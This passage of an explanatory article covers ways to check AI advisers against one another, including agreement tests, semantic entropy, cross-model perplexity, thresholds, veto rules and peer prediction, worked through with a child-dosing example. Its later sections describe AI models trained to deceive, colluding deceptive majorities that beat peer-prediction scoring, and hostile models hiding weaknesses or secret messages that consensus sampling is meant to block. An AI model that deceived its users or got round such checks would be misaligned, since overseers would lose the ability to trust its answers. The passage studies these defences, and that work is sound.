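Li and colleagues used models that are now old, and their system writes a new answer instead of taking a vote. Chen's comparison is closer to asking a panel of systems. It used six models of roughly similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three from the best one. Using different models improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, and by 1 to 5 points in each of 60 splits of the data. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. On competition mathematics, the advantage was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

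The two results are consistent because mixing helps when the advisers are about equally good, while repeating the best one works better when the others are much weaker. Someone who doesn't know which adviser is best has another reason to mix them, since a vote limits the damage from a bad choice, as it did with the coding agents' worst program.

### Testing a panel before relying on it

A person cannot tell whether a panel of AI systems is good from how often its members agree. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if all the systems depend on the same representation of the material, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. Someone has to supply judgements from outside the panel to tell the two apart.

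The parent can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking each adviser, in separate sessions, whether 660 milligrams is within the limit and whether it exceeds the limit. If two advisers answer yes to both questions, they share an error, since one of those answers must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreements in models' written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The rest were consistent mistakes, which can be found only with an answer key.

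A fuller test takes four steps:

1. Collect representative questions with known answers, for example from a pharmacist. Unpublished questions are best, because models may have seen published ones in training.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a right answer and what counts as an unacceptable one.
3. Put every question to each adviser in a fresh session, with the wording and sources it will have in real use.
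4. Ask the most accurate adviser each question several more times, to see whether repeated answers would do as well as the panel.

In a hypothetical test of three advisers on 300 questions, the counts might be:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Adviser A wrong | 15 |
| Adviser B wrong | 24 |
| Adviser C wrong | 30 |
| A and B both wrong | 6 |
| All three wrong | 4 |
| At least two right | 288 |
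| All three give the same answer | 250 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 3 |

Out of 300 questions, A is wrong on 15 and B on 24. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 15 × 24 / 300 = 1.2 questions. Both are wrong on six, which suggests a shared weakness. A majority vote is right on 288 questions and A alone on 285, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

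No method of choosing among these answers could be right on more than 296 questions. Chen uses this ceiling to test whether a panel is worthwhile. The true rate at which all three systems are wrong, β, could plausibly be as low as 0.5%, so if A's true accuracy is 95%, choosing among the three can add at most about 4.5 percentage points. If that is too little to justify using a panel, the person can stop there.

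This panel is more useful to someone who acts only when all three systems agree. They agree on 250 of the 300 questions and are wrong on three of those, or 1.2%, compared with A's 5% over all 300. With so few errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. The results apply only to the versions tested, so the person should repeat the test when a developer changes a model.

When errors could kill, it may be impractical to ask enough questions to show that the systems err independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when failures must be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

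## Comparing answers and deciding when to raise an alarm

Counting how often advisers agree is easy when their answers are numbers or letters. But most advice is prose, and two advisers can agree in different words or disagree in almost the same ones. A program that compares prose answers has to identify the claims in each, then decide how much conflict justifies an alarm, meaning a warning to check before acting.

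### From prose to claims

The comparison takes three steps:

1. Split each answer into claims that can be true or false on their own.
2. Match claims from different answers by meaning.
3. Decide whether the matched claims support or contradict each other, or whether one answer is silent on the point.

A language model usually splits the answers into claims, and it may correct mistakes while doing so. If an adviser gives the limit as 660 milligrams, the model may change it to 300, which removes the error before the answers are compared. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the model to copy every claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. The same method extracts at most ten claims from an answer, which would leave much of a long report unchecked.

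Matching relies on entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two claims mean the same thing if each entails the other, as with "the limit is 300 milligrams" and "the limit is 0.3 grams". By contrast, "at most 300 milligrams every six hours" entails "at most 300 milligrams in a single dose", but the second doesn't entail the first because it sets no interval between doses.

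This test can be too strict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different, although the exact day probably didn't matter to the person asking.

*MultiCaption* (2026), which compares claims about images and videos, counts two claims as contradictory only if they cannot both be true, so a claim that is merely less specific than another does not contradict it. This rule avoids many false alarms, but it can miss a dangerous difference between two pieces of advice.

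### A condition that only one answer mentions

Suppose the parent asks two advisers whether a 20-kilogram child can have a medicine for a fever. Both say yes. Their hypothetical answers contain these claims:

| Point | Adviser A | Adviser B | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | At most 300 milligrams | At most 0.3 grams | Same meaning |
| Shortest safe gap between doses | Four hours | Six hours | Contradiction |
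| Side effects | Most children have none | An overdose can damage the liver | Different emphasis |
| Other medicines | Nothing | Don't give it if the child has just had a cold remedy that contains the same drug | Omission |

A program that compared only the conclusions would report agreement. A test for contradictions would find the conflict over timing but would not flag the last row, because nothing in adviser A's answer conflicts with B's warning. Yet if the child has just had 300 milligrams of the drug in a cold remedy, a parent who follows A's answer will double the dose.

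The parent can turn B's warning into a question and ask A in a fresh session: "Can a child who has just had a cold remedy containing this drug have a dose of it?" If A answers no, the advisers agree and A's first answer was incomplete. If A answers yes, they contradict each other on an important point.

Farquhar and colleagues used a similar step to check biographies that GPT-4 had written. A second version of a passage might cover a person's profession instead of their family, so the two were hard to compare. They therefore had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions afresh.

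Once a program has labelled the claims, it needs a rule for combining the labels. *EdgeJury* (2026), which checks one final answer against several models' earlier answers, uses a cautious rule: it marks a claim as contradicted if even one earlier answer contradicts it, however many support it. Otherwise, the claim is consistent if at least three answers support it and uncertain if fewer do.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) uses an average instead. Its method, FINCH-ZK, compares each sentence of an answer with answers that several models gave to reworded versions of the question. An answer scores 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither.

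Suppose four answers have equal weight and the program flags sentences that score 0.6 or more. If one answer contradicts a sentence and the other three don't address it, the sentence scores 0.625 and is flagged. If the other three support the sentence, it scores 0.25 and is not flagged. *EdgeJury*'s rule would mark the sentence as contradicted in both cases.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi tested FINCH-ZK on 847 answers that people had already checked for errors. It flagged 53.2% of the answers that contained an error, and 83.8% of the answers it flagged contained one. When the program judged whole answers instead of separate sentences, it found only 31.6% of the faulty ones. When all the comparison answers came from one model, the share it found fell only slightly, to 51.8%, but more of its alarms were false.

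Both methods start from the claims in one answer and look for support in the others. If they started from adviser A's answer, neither would check B's warning about the cold remedy, because A never mentions it. The answers therefore have to be compared in both directions, and if one omits a safety condition, the parent should treat that as a reason to ask.

### Semantic entropy

A method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2024 was a starting point for much of this work. It compares repeated answers from a single model to find arbitrary errors, meaning those that change from one run to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

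The program samples about ten answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and measures how widely the answers are spread among the groups. In its simplest form, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group) × ln(share of answers in that group)

The sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If seven answers are 300 milligrams and three are 660, it is 0.61. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high figure means the model may be guessing.

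Researchers usually rate such warnings by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect warning scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and question set. A version that ignored meaning, and so counted different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty, averaged 0.69.

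A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method isn't suited to such errors, which can come from mistakes in the training data. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that the method covered only "one little corner" of the problem.

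In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and self-consistent errors were selected for having none.

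On a set of science questions, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as models grew, but errors that a model repeated consistently did not. If that trend holds for newer models, a growing share of their errors will be ones that asking the same model again cannot reveal.

A different model can reveal many of them. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error consistently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore measured how far a model's answers differ in meaning from other models' answers:

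total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

This total is high if the model contradicts itself or repeats an answer that the other models don't give. On short factual questions, the total predicted GPT-4o's errors with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for differences among GPT-4o's own answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so the gain was small and the total was still a weak warning of errors.

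The measure worked best when questions had one right answer that models tended to phrase similarly. It was much less useful for summaries, since two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

Comparing written answers takes time and computing power because the second model has to write its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) proposes a check that needs less of both. The second model only reads the first model's answer, and a program measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the wording.

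A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that has learned the right date, 1941, will probably give "1942" a low probability. *Cross-model perplexity* combines these probabilities into one figure:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ)

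Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability the second model assigns to token i, given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. If it assigns each of four tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If the last token's probability drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 3.42.

Because the formula takes an average, one wrong figure can have little effect on the score of a long answer. If the unlikely token is one of 100, and the other 99 still each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.16. Scoring each claim separately may therefore help. On school mathematics, though, Gorbett and Jana found that scoring only the final number was slightly less effective than scoring all the working.

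The check needs only text from the first model but token probabilities from the second. Ordinary chat products don't show those probabilities, but someone who runs an open-weight model can get them in a single pass through the answer.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The gap was much smaller on school mathematics, at 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the model's own uncertainty performed better.

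Gorbett and Jana also compared their method with simply having the second model answer the question and seeing whether the answers matched. These are the average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate:

| Questions | Cross-model perplexity | Comparing the two models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | 0.68 | 0.78 |
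| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Perplexity is a sensible choice for a company that has to screen millions of answers cheaply, but a parent with one important question should get a second answer.

The method can also penalise a correct answer for unusual wording, and it fails when the second model has the same gap in its knowledge, because the wrong answer then doesn't look unlikely. For one pair of similarly accurate models on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. All the models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to leading systems.

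### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Comparing answers produces no warning when advisers share an error, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for other ways to detect shared errors. One is the consistency test, which involves asking each adviser separately whether 660 milligrams is within the limit and whether it exceeds the limit. If two advisers each answer yes to both questions, they must share an error.

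Suppose two advisers judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the test reveals the error. In the other four, at least one adviser rejects the true claim. If both reject it, they accept one claim and reject the other, as two correct advisers would, so the test misses the error.

No method that uses only these yes-or-no verdicts can find those last cases, because the verdicts would be identical if the true and false claims were swapped and the advisers were right. The test also finds fewer errors as advisers become more consistent, even if they are no more accurate.

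Each pair must contain exactly one true claim. "The limit is at least 400 milligrams" and "the limit is below 400 milligrams" form a proper pair. "This drug is safer than that one" and "this drug is more dangerous than that one" do not, because both claims are false if the drugs are equally safe.

The test left most of the risk unmeasured in Gorbett and colleagues' data. They corrected for the models' tendency to say yes and looked at pairs where two models accepted the same claim. On three of the question sets, that claim was false in 8% to 37% of typical cases, but the test could prove this in only 2% to 11%.

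They also trained detectors to rank the claims that two models had accepted, with the most likely shared errors first. The detectors use the models' internal activity, so only someone with access to it can run them. On the subjects used in training, the better type of detector had an average AUROC of 0.82. Depending on the subject, 31% to 48% of the claims in the tenth it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random.

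On new subjects, the detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. For a set of simple factual statements, reviewing the most suspicious tenth had found 78% of the false agreements, but it found only 38% when the detector was trained on other subjects. On questions about common misconceptions, a detector trained on other subjects was barely better than choosing claims at random. In some tests it did worse than chance.

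Reading both models' activity was no better than reading one model's. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.90. A more accurate judge of the claims may therefore find shared errors better than a special detector does.

### Testing a unanimous answer with counter-evidence

Another approach is to look for evidence against the answer that everyone gives. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried this on multiple-choice medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong*. What they call a panel is eight answers to each question, all generated with some randomness by one model, Qwen3-8B. The results therefore concern agreement among one model's answers, and they don't show how often a panel of different models would be wrong.

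All eight first answers matched on 59% of questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On two other sets, 17.7% and 22.3% of unanimous answers were wrong, and on a set meant to challenge experts, 79.0% were wrong.

For each unanimous answer, the researchers had the model write search queries for evidence that might contradict it. They retrieved up to eight documents, showed them to the model and asked it to answer eight more times. They told the model to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it. They counted the consensus as changed if the original answer lost its majority.

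Across the three main sets, a wrong consensus changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3% to 5.5%. In one case, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight answers named a bacterium that typically causes pneumonia outside hospital. After reading documents about infections caught in hospital, the model gave the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, all eight times.

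The documents, rather than the pressure to reconsider, caused the changes. When the researchers challenged the model on MedQA without showing it any documents, no consensus changed. When they showed it irrelevant documents, only 1.0% of the wrong consensuses changed. When they showed it the real documents with a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong consensuses and 3.6% of the correct ones changed.

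Wrong unanimous answers changed at a much higher rate than correct ones, but most unanimous answers were correct. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers changed, as did about 27 of the 646 correct ones, so only about a third of the changes were to answers that had been wrong. Of the roughly 705 answers that did not change, 86 (12.2%) were wrong, only slightly below the 13.4% before the test.

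Models also react differently to counter-evidence. Llama-3.1-8B changed a wrong consensus in up to 54.2% of cases, but it also changed a correct one in up to 28.3%. A changed answer doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, so a parent who tries this would still need to read the evidence itself.

### Choosing a threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more answers that are correct.

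In a hypothetical example, one adviser answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Four other advisers check each answer. They all share 20 of the errors, so none of them objects. Each checker has an 80% chance of contradicting any of the other 30 errors, and a 10% chance of contradicting a correct answer, all independently. The expected results are:

| Contradictions needed for an alarm | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of answers without an alarm that are wrong |
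|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 327 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 38 | 0 | 3.8% |

No threshold catches the 20 shared errors. Raising an alarm at the first contradiction, as *EdgeJury*'s rule does, misses the fewest errors but also flags about a third of the correct answers. Because so many correct answers are flagged, the unflagged answers are less reliable on average than they would be with a threshold of two contradictions.

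The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from three to two adds about ten false alarms for each extra error caught, and lowering it from two to one adds about 360. If a false alarm means ringing a pharmacist, and a missed error could put a child in hospital, ten calls are clearly worthwhile. It is harder to say whether 360 are, and a parent who gets that many false alarms may stop ringing.

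The value of an alarm also depends on how common errors are. FINCH-ZK's published results imply that about a third of its test answers contained an error, and that it flagged about 5% of the sound ones. If 50 in 1,000 answers were wrong, and it caught the same share of errors and flagged the same share of sound answers, it would catch 27 errors and raise 49 false alarms. About 35% of its alarms would then be right, compared with 83.8% in the published test.

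A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In Ding's data on graduate science questions, accepting any answer that GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time led to the 48% error rate mentioned earlier. With the same threshold, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step, had an error rate of 28%.

The safest way to set a threshold is to use questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues did this for their unanimous medical answers. They scored each answer by combining the counter-evidence test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, then chose a threshold that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%, with 95% confidence. On MedQA, 55% of the unanimous answers were accepted, and 9.0% of those accepted were wrong.

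That guarantee holds on average across all questions, but it may not hold within a single subject. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, so a hospital using this threshold elsewhere would need a stricter one for its emergency department.

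## Settling a disagreement by a fixed rule

When advisers disagree, the person who consulted them still has to decide whether to act. One way to decide is to choose a rule for combining their answers before asking the question, and then follow it. This at least prevents the person from picking whichever rule gives the answer they hoped for.

Suppose a child took a cold remedy two hours ago, and a parent wants to give a fever medicine that contains the same drug. The label requires at least four hours between doses, so the right answer is to wait. The parent asks five advisers, "Is it safe to give the dose now?" Four say yes and one says no. The parent knows from earlier tests that the four are right on 80%, 80%, 70% and 70% of such questions, and that the fifth is right on 90%.

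| Rule | How it treats these five answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Four votes beat one | Yes |
| Weighted vote | More accurate advisers count for more, but the four still win | Yes |
| Unanimity | The answers don't all match | No answer |
| Veto | One warning of danger is enough | No |
| Escalation | Any disagreement goes to a pharmacist | The pharmacist decides |

Both voting rules give the dangerous answer here, even though the panel's answers included the right one. No rule that picks one of the panel's answers can exceed the 1 − β ceiling, but that limit does not explain this error.

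### How much each vote should count

An adviser that is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its odds are 9 to 1. If the advisers' errors are independent, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the parent can multiply the odds of the advisers that say yes and divide by the odds of the one that says no:

odds of yes = (4 × 4 × 2.33 × 2.33) / 9 = 9.7

That is a 91% chance that the dose is safe. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give the weight for a question with K options:

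weight = ln((K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

They prove that no other way of combining independent answers is more accurate on average. If all the advisers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority is the best rule. One very accurate adviser can outvote the rest. If the dissenter were right 99% of the time, its odds of 99 to 1 would exceed the other four advisers' combined odds of 87 to 1.

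The calculation depends heavily on the advisers making their errors independently. If all four advisers that said yes overlooked the cold remedy for the same reason, their votes carry about as much information as one. Counting them as one vote with odds of 4 to 1, against the dissenter's 9 to 1, gives only a 31% chance that the dose is safe.

Few people know how accurate their advisers are. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy without an answer key, from how often the advisers' answers match. They then weight each adviser's vote by its estimated accuracy, which beat a simple majority on every dataset they tried, including one from a maternal health programme. But advisers that make the same errors also match often, so this method could give them too much weight.

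Ai and colleagues also examined the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than expected from the pattern of answers. In human crowds, it can find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. For language models, they prove that it favours the right answer no more strongly than a majority vote does, and suggest that models have less of the common bias it corrects. They first assume that the models' errors are independent, then extend the result to a more general case without that assumption.

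### When a wrong yes costs far more than a wrong no

A 91% chance that the dose is safe isn't enough if a double dose would be much worse than a few more hours of fever. If it would be 100 times worse, giving the dose has an expected harm of 9.4% × 100 = 9.4, and withholding it has an expected harm of 90.6% × 1 = 0.9. At that ratio, the parent should give the dose only if the odds that it is safe exceed 100 to 1.

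A veto reaches the same decision without any estimate of accuracy or cost. Its drawback is that it refuses many safe doses. Suppose parents ask 1,000 such questions, and the dose is dangerous in 50 cases. Each of five advisers misses 20% of the real dangers and objects to 10% of the safe doses. The expected results are:

| Objections needed to refuse | Dangers missed, independent errors | Safe doses refused, independent errors | Dangers missed, ρ = 0.4 | Safe doses refused, ρ = 0.4 |
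|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 2.9 | 8 | 8.3 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 77 | 4.7 | 125 |
| 1 (veto) | 0.02 | 389 | 2.0 | 227 |

The last two columns use a model from Liu, in which some questions are harder than others for every adviser. If each adviser's error rate is e, the chance that all M are wrong is:

chance that all M are wrong = product of (ek + j)/(k + j) for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

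With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, the veto misses 3.9% of dangers, because all five advisers miss them. A calculation that assumed the advisers' errors were independent would give only 0.03%.

Correlation still strengthens the case for a veto, because it weakens the majority vote even more than it weakens the veto. At ρ = 0.4, the majority rule is best if missing a danger is less than about 15 times as bad as refusing a safe dose. Requiring two objections is best between about 15 and 37 times, and a veto is best above that. If errors were independent, the veto would be best only above about 970 times. The parent, who considers missing a danger 100 times as bad and has no reason to assume independence, should use the veto.

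Letting any one system veto an action is cautious only when not acting is the safe choice. Delaying a fever medicine rarely does harm, but skipping insulin can be as dangerous as doubling it. The effect of a veto also depends on how the question is worded. If a parent asks, "Is it safe to skip the dose?", one objection leads to giving it. When both choices can do serious harm, a person should resolve the disagreement.

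Escalation also reduces needless refusals. In the correlated example, the advisers disagree on about 232 of the 1,000 questions. If a pharmacist answered all of those correctly, the number of safe doses refused would fall from 227 to the 14 that all five advisers objected to. The two missed dangers would remain, because all five advisers accepted those answers and the pharmacist would not be consulted.

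Escalation could also cover unanimous answers that look suspicious, but the final vote is little help in finding them. In Wang and colleagues' medical tests, which compared eight answers from one model, the level of final agreement separated right from wrong consensus barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.512. Their score based on explanations and counter-evidence reached 0.696.

### Repeating a decision to make failures rarer

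A system that makes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, has an almost 10% chance of getting at least one badly wrong. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *reliability amplification*, which combines several runs of a mostly reliable system into one that fails less often. He was thinking mainly of a system that occasionally acts against its user's interests, rather than one that makes unintentional mistakes.

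In the simplest version, three copies of the system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy goes bad independently with probability ε, the bad copies are a majority with probability:

chance that at least two of three are bad = 3ε² − 2ε³

With ε at 1%, that is about one chance in 3,400. Exactly one copy goes bad about 3% of the time. If the system then chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the total failure rate would be back at 1%. The two good copies must therefore be better than chance at recognising a good proposal. The failure rate approaches one in 3,400 as they get closer to always recognising one.

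A fixed rule works only if the copies don't fail on the same questions. If each copy fails 60% of the time on a particular question, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, so voting is worse than using one copy. Christiano's scheme assumes that a copy is unlikely to fail on any given question. He treated questions that reliably cause failure as a separate problem.

The good copies also have to agree on an answer. Suppose a question has 99 acceptable answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. Unless the copies can converge on an acceptable answer, nothing distinguishes the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. A bad copy that was much more capable than the others could also propose a harmful answer that they couldn't recognize as harmful.

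Watts and Sokol avoid the need for matching answers by using checkers that only approve or reject. If too few approve an answer, the system discards it and generates another. The share of accepted answers that are bad is:

failure rate = b × p_bad / (b × p_bad + (1 − b) × p_good)

Here b is the share of generated answers that are bad, and p_bad and p_good are the chances that a bad or a good answer gets enough approvals. With six checkers, the failure rate on the maths problem described earlier fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In a second test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password from an attacker, and its failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

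Watts and Sokol report that an answer needed four approvals out of six. However, their predicted failure rates, 15.5% and 2.2%, follow from their formula only if three approvals were enough. With four, the predicted rate for the maths problem is about 3.7%, so the published results may understate how well the stricter rule can work.

Adding checkers keeps lowering the failure rate only if some safe answer wins approval more often than every unsafe one. If the checkers share a mistake and approve one wrong answer more often than any right one, a stricter threshold will favour that wrong answer. Watts and Sokol estimate that their method could reach one failure in a trillion on the maths problem for about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But they based their estimates on samples of at most 100 answers, which could easily miss a rare wrong answer that the checkers tend to approve.

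Repetition helps even less when the repeated answers come from one line of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines systems that check a model's answer at several points while the model is still working on a problem. Each answer shares most of its reasoning with the one before, so if that reasoning is wrong, so are the answers. Similarly, if a parent asks one adviser "Are you sure?" three times in one conversation, the three replies count as only about one vote.

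### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005 as a way to score advisers without using questions that have known answers. An adviser scores well if its answer helps to predict another adviser's answer. Two honest advisers respond to the same facts, so each one's answer should carry some information about the other's.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. They use a third model, which they call the expert, to estimate the probability of adviser B's answer before and after it reads adviser A's. Adviser A's score is:

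score = ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before)

Suppose the expert gives B's answer a probability of 40%, and raises it to 80% after reading A's. A then scores ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. If A's answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 20%, A would have scored −0.69. The program repeats this for every pair of advisers and adds up the scores.

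A good score doesn't require A and B to agree. An adviser that works through a tricky conversion correctly may help the expert predict the mistake a weaker adviser will make, but the weaker adviser is less help in predicting the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same beliefs about how the answers are related, and all the others are honest, then no adviser can expect to raise its score by lying, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a higher score. They also show that shared beliefs become less necessary when the pool of advisers and experts is large and varied. But these results only cover an adviser that lies on its own, not a group that lies together. The incentive also works only on a model that is trained on the score or tries to maximise it, so for someone who consults commercial chatbots, the score only ranks their answers.

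Advisers can also score well by being predictable for the wrong reasons. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that in the original 2005 method, a group that gives uninformative answers can sometimes earn at least as much as an honest one. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this kind of problem is unavoidable if participants can coordinate on something easy to observe. In the dosing case, the advisers would predict one another very well if they all based their answers on the name of the drug and ignored the cold remedy.

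Gao and colleagues found a simpler remedy in comparing some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator. This gave stronger incentives for honesty than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and needed less access to the truth. For a panel of AI advisers, that would mean having a pharmacist check a random sample of the answers.

Qiu and colleagues tested their version on 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a judge model 50 times larger than the expert worked less well.

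Weak experts were often better than strong ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the answer for itself, while a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and earns a lower score. The pattern isn't dependable, though. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with one small expert but only 44% with a somewhat larger one.

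The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the less accurate models tended to score higher.

In one test with four advisers, deception lowered an adviser's score when only one was deceptive but raised it when two or three were. The scoring worked better against deceptive majorities with a much smaller expert. Peer prediction may therefore help a developer train or compare models, but it is a poor way for a parent to settle one urgent question.

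### Consensus sampling

The rules so far use only the answers that advisers give. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also uses the probability that each model would have given a particular answer. The paper addresses harm that nobody can find by examining the output, such as a hidden weakness in a program or a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. A safe model would have been extremely unlikely to produce such an output.

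The method has three settings: the number of models, k; the number assumed to be safe, s; and the maximum number of attempts, R. Nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. The procedure is:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would give exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (mean of the s smallest of these probabilities) / (mean of all k).
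4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 to an answer. The mean of the two smallest is 0.105 and the mean of all three is 0.17, so the procedure accepts the answer about 62% of the time (0.105/0.17). The procedure never accepts an answer that only one model would ever give, because the two smallest probabilities are both zero.

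The division in step 3 is what limits a hostile model. The chance of generating an answer in one attempt is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying that by the chance of accepting it cancels the mean of all k and leaves:

chance of returning an answer in one attempt = mean of its s smallest probabilities

A hostile model can make its favourite answer come up more often, but the procedure then accepts that answer proportionately less often. The mean of the s smallest probabilities is never more than the mean among the s safest models. Adding up all the unsafe answers, and allowing for R attempts, gives the main result:

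chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer and R is 10, the procedure has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of returning an unsafe answer, even if the third model's answers are always unsafe. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write a definition down.

The next example shows how often the procedure abstains. Models A and B are safe and choose between two acceptable doses, while C always gives the dangerous one:

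| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of returning it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 60% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 250 mg | 40% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 660 mg | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each attempt returns an answer 45% of the time, so the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Model C can't get 660 milligrams through, but it does make the procedure abstain more often. In general:

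chance of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R

Z, the chance of returning any answer in one attempt, depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the procedure abstains at most 0.9^R of the time after R attempts, which is 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for fifty. But fifty attempts also allow five times as much risk as ten.

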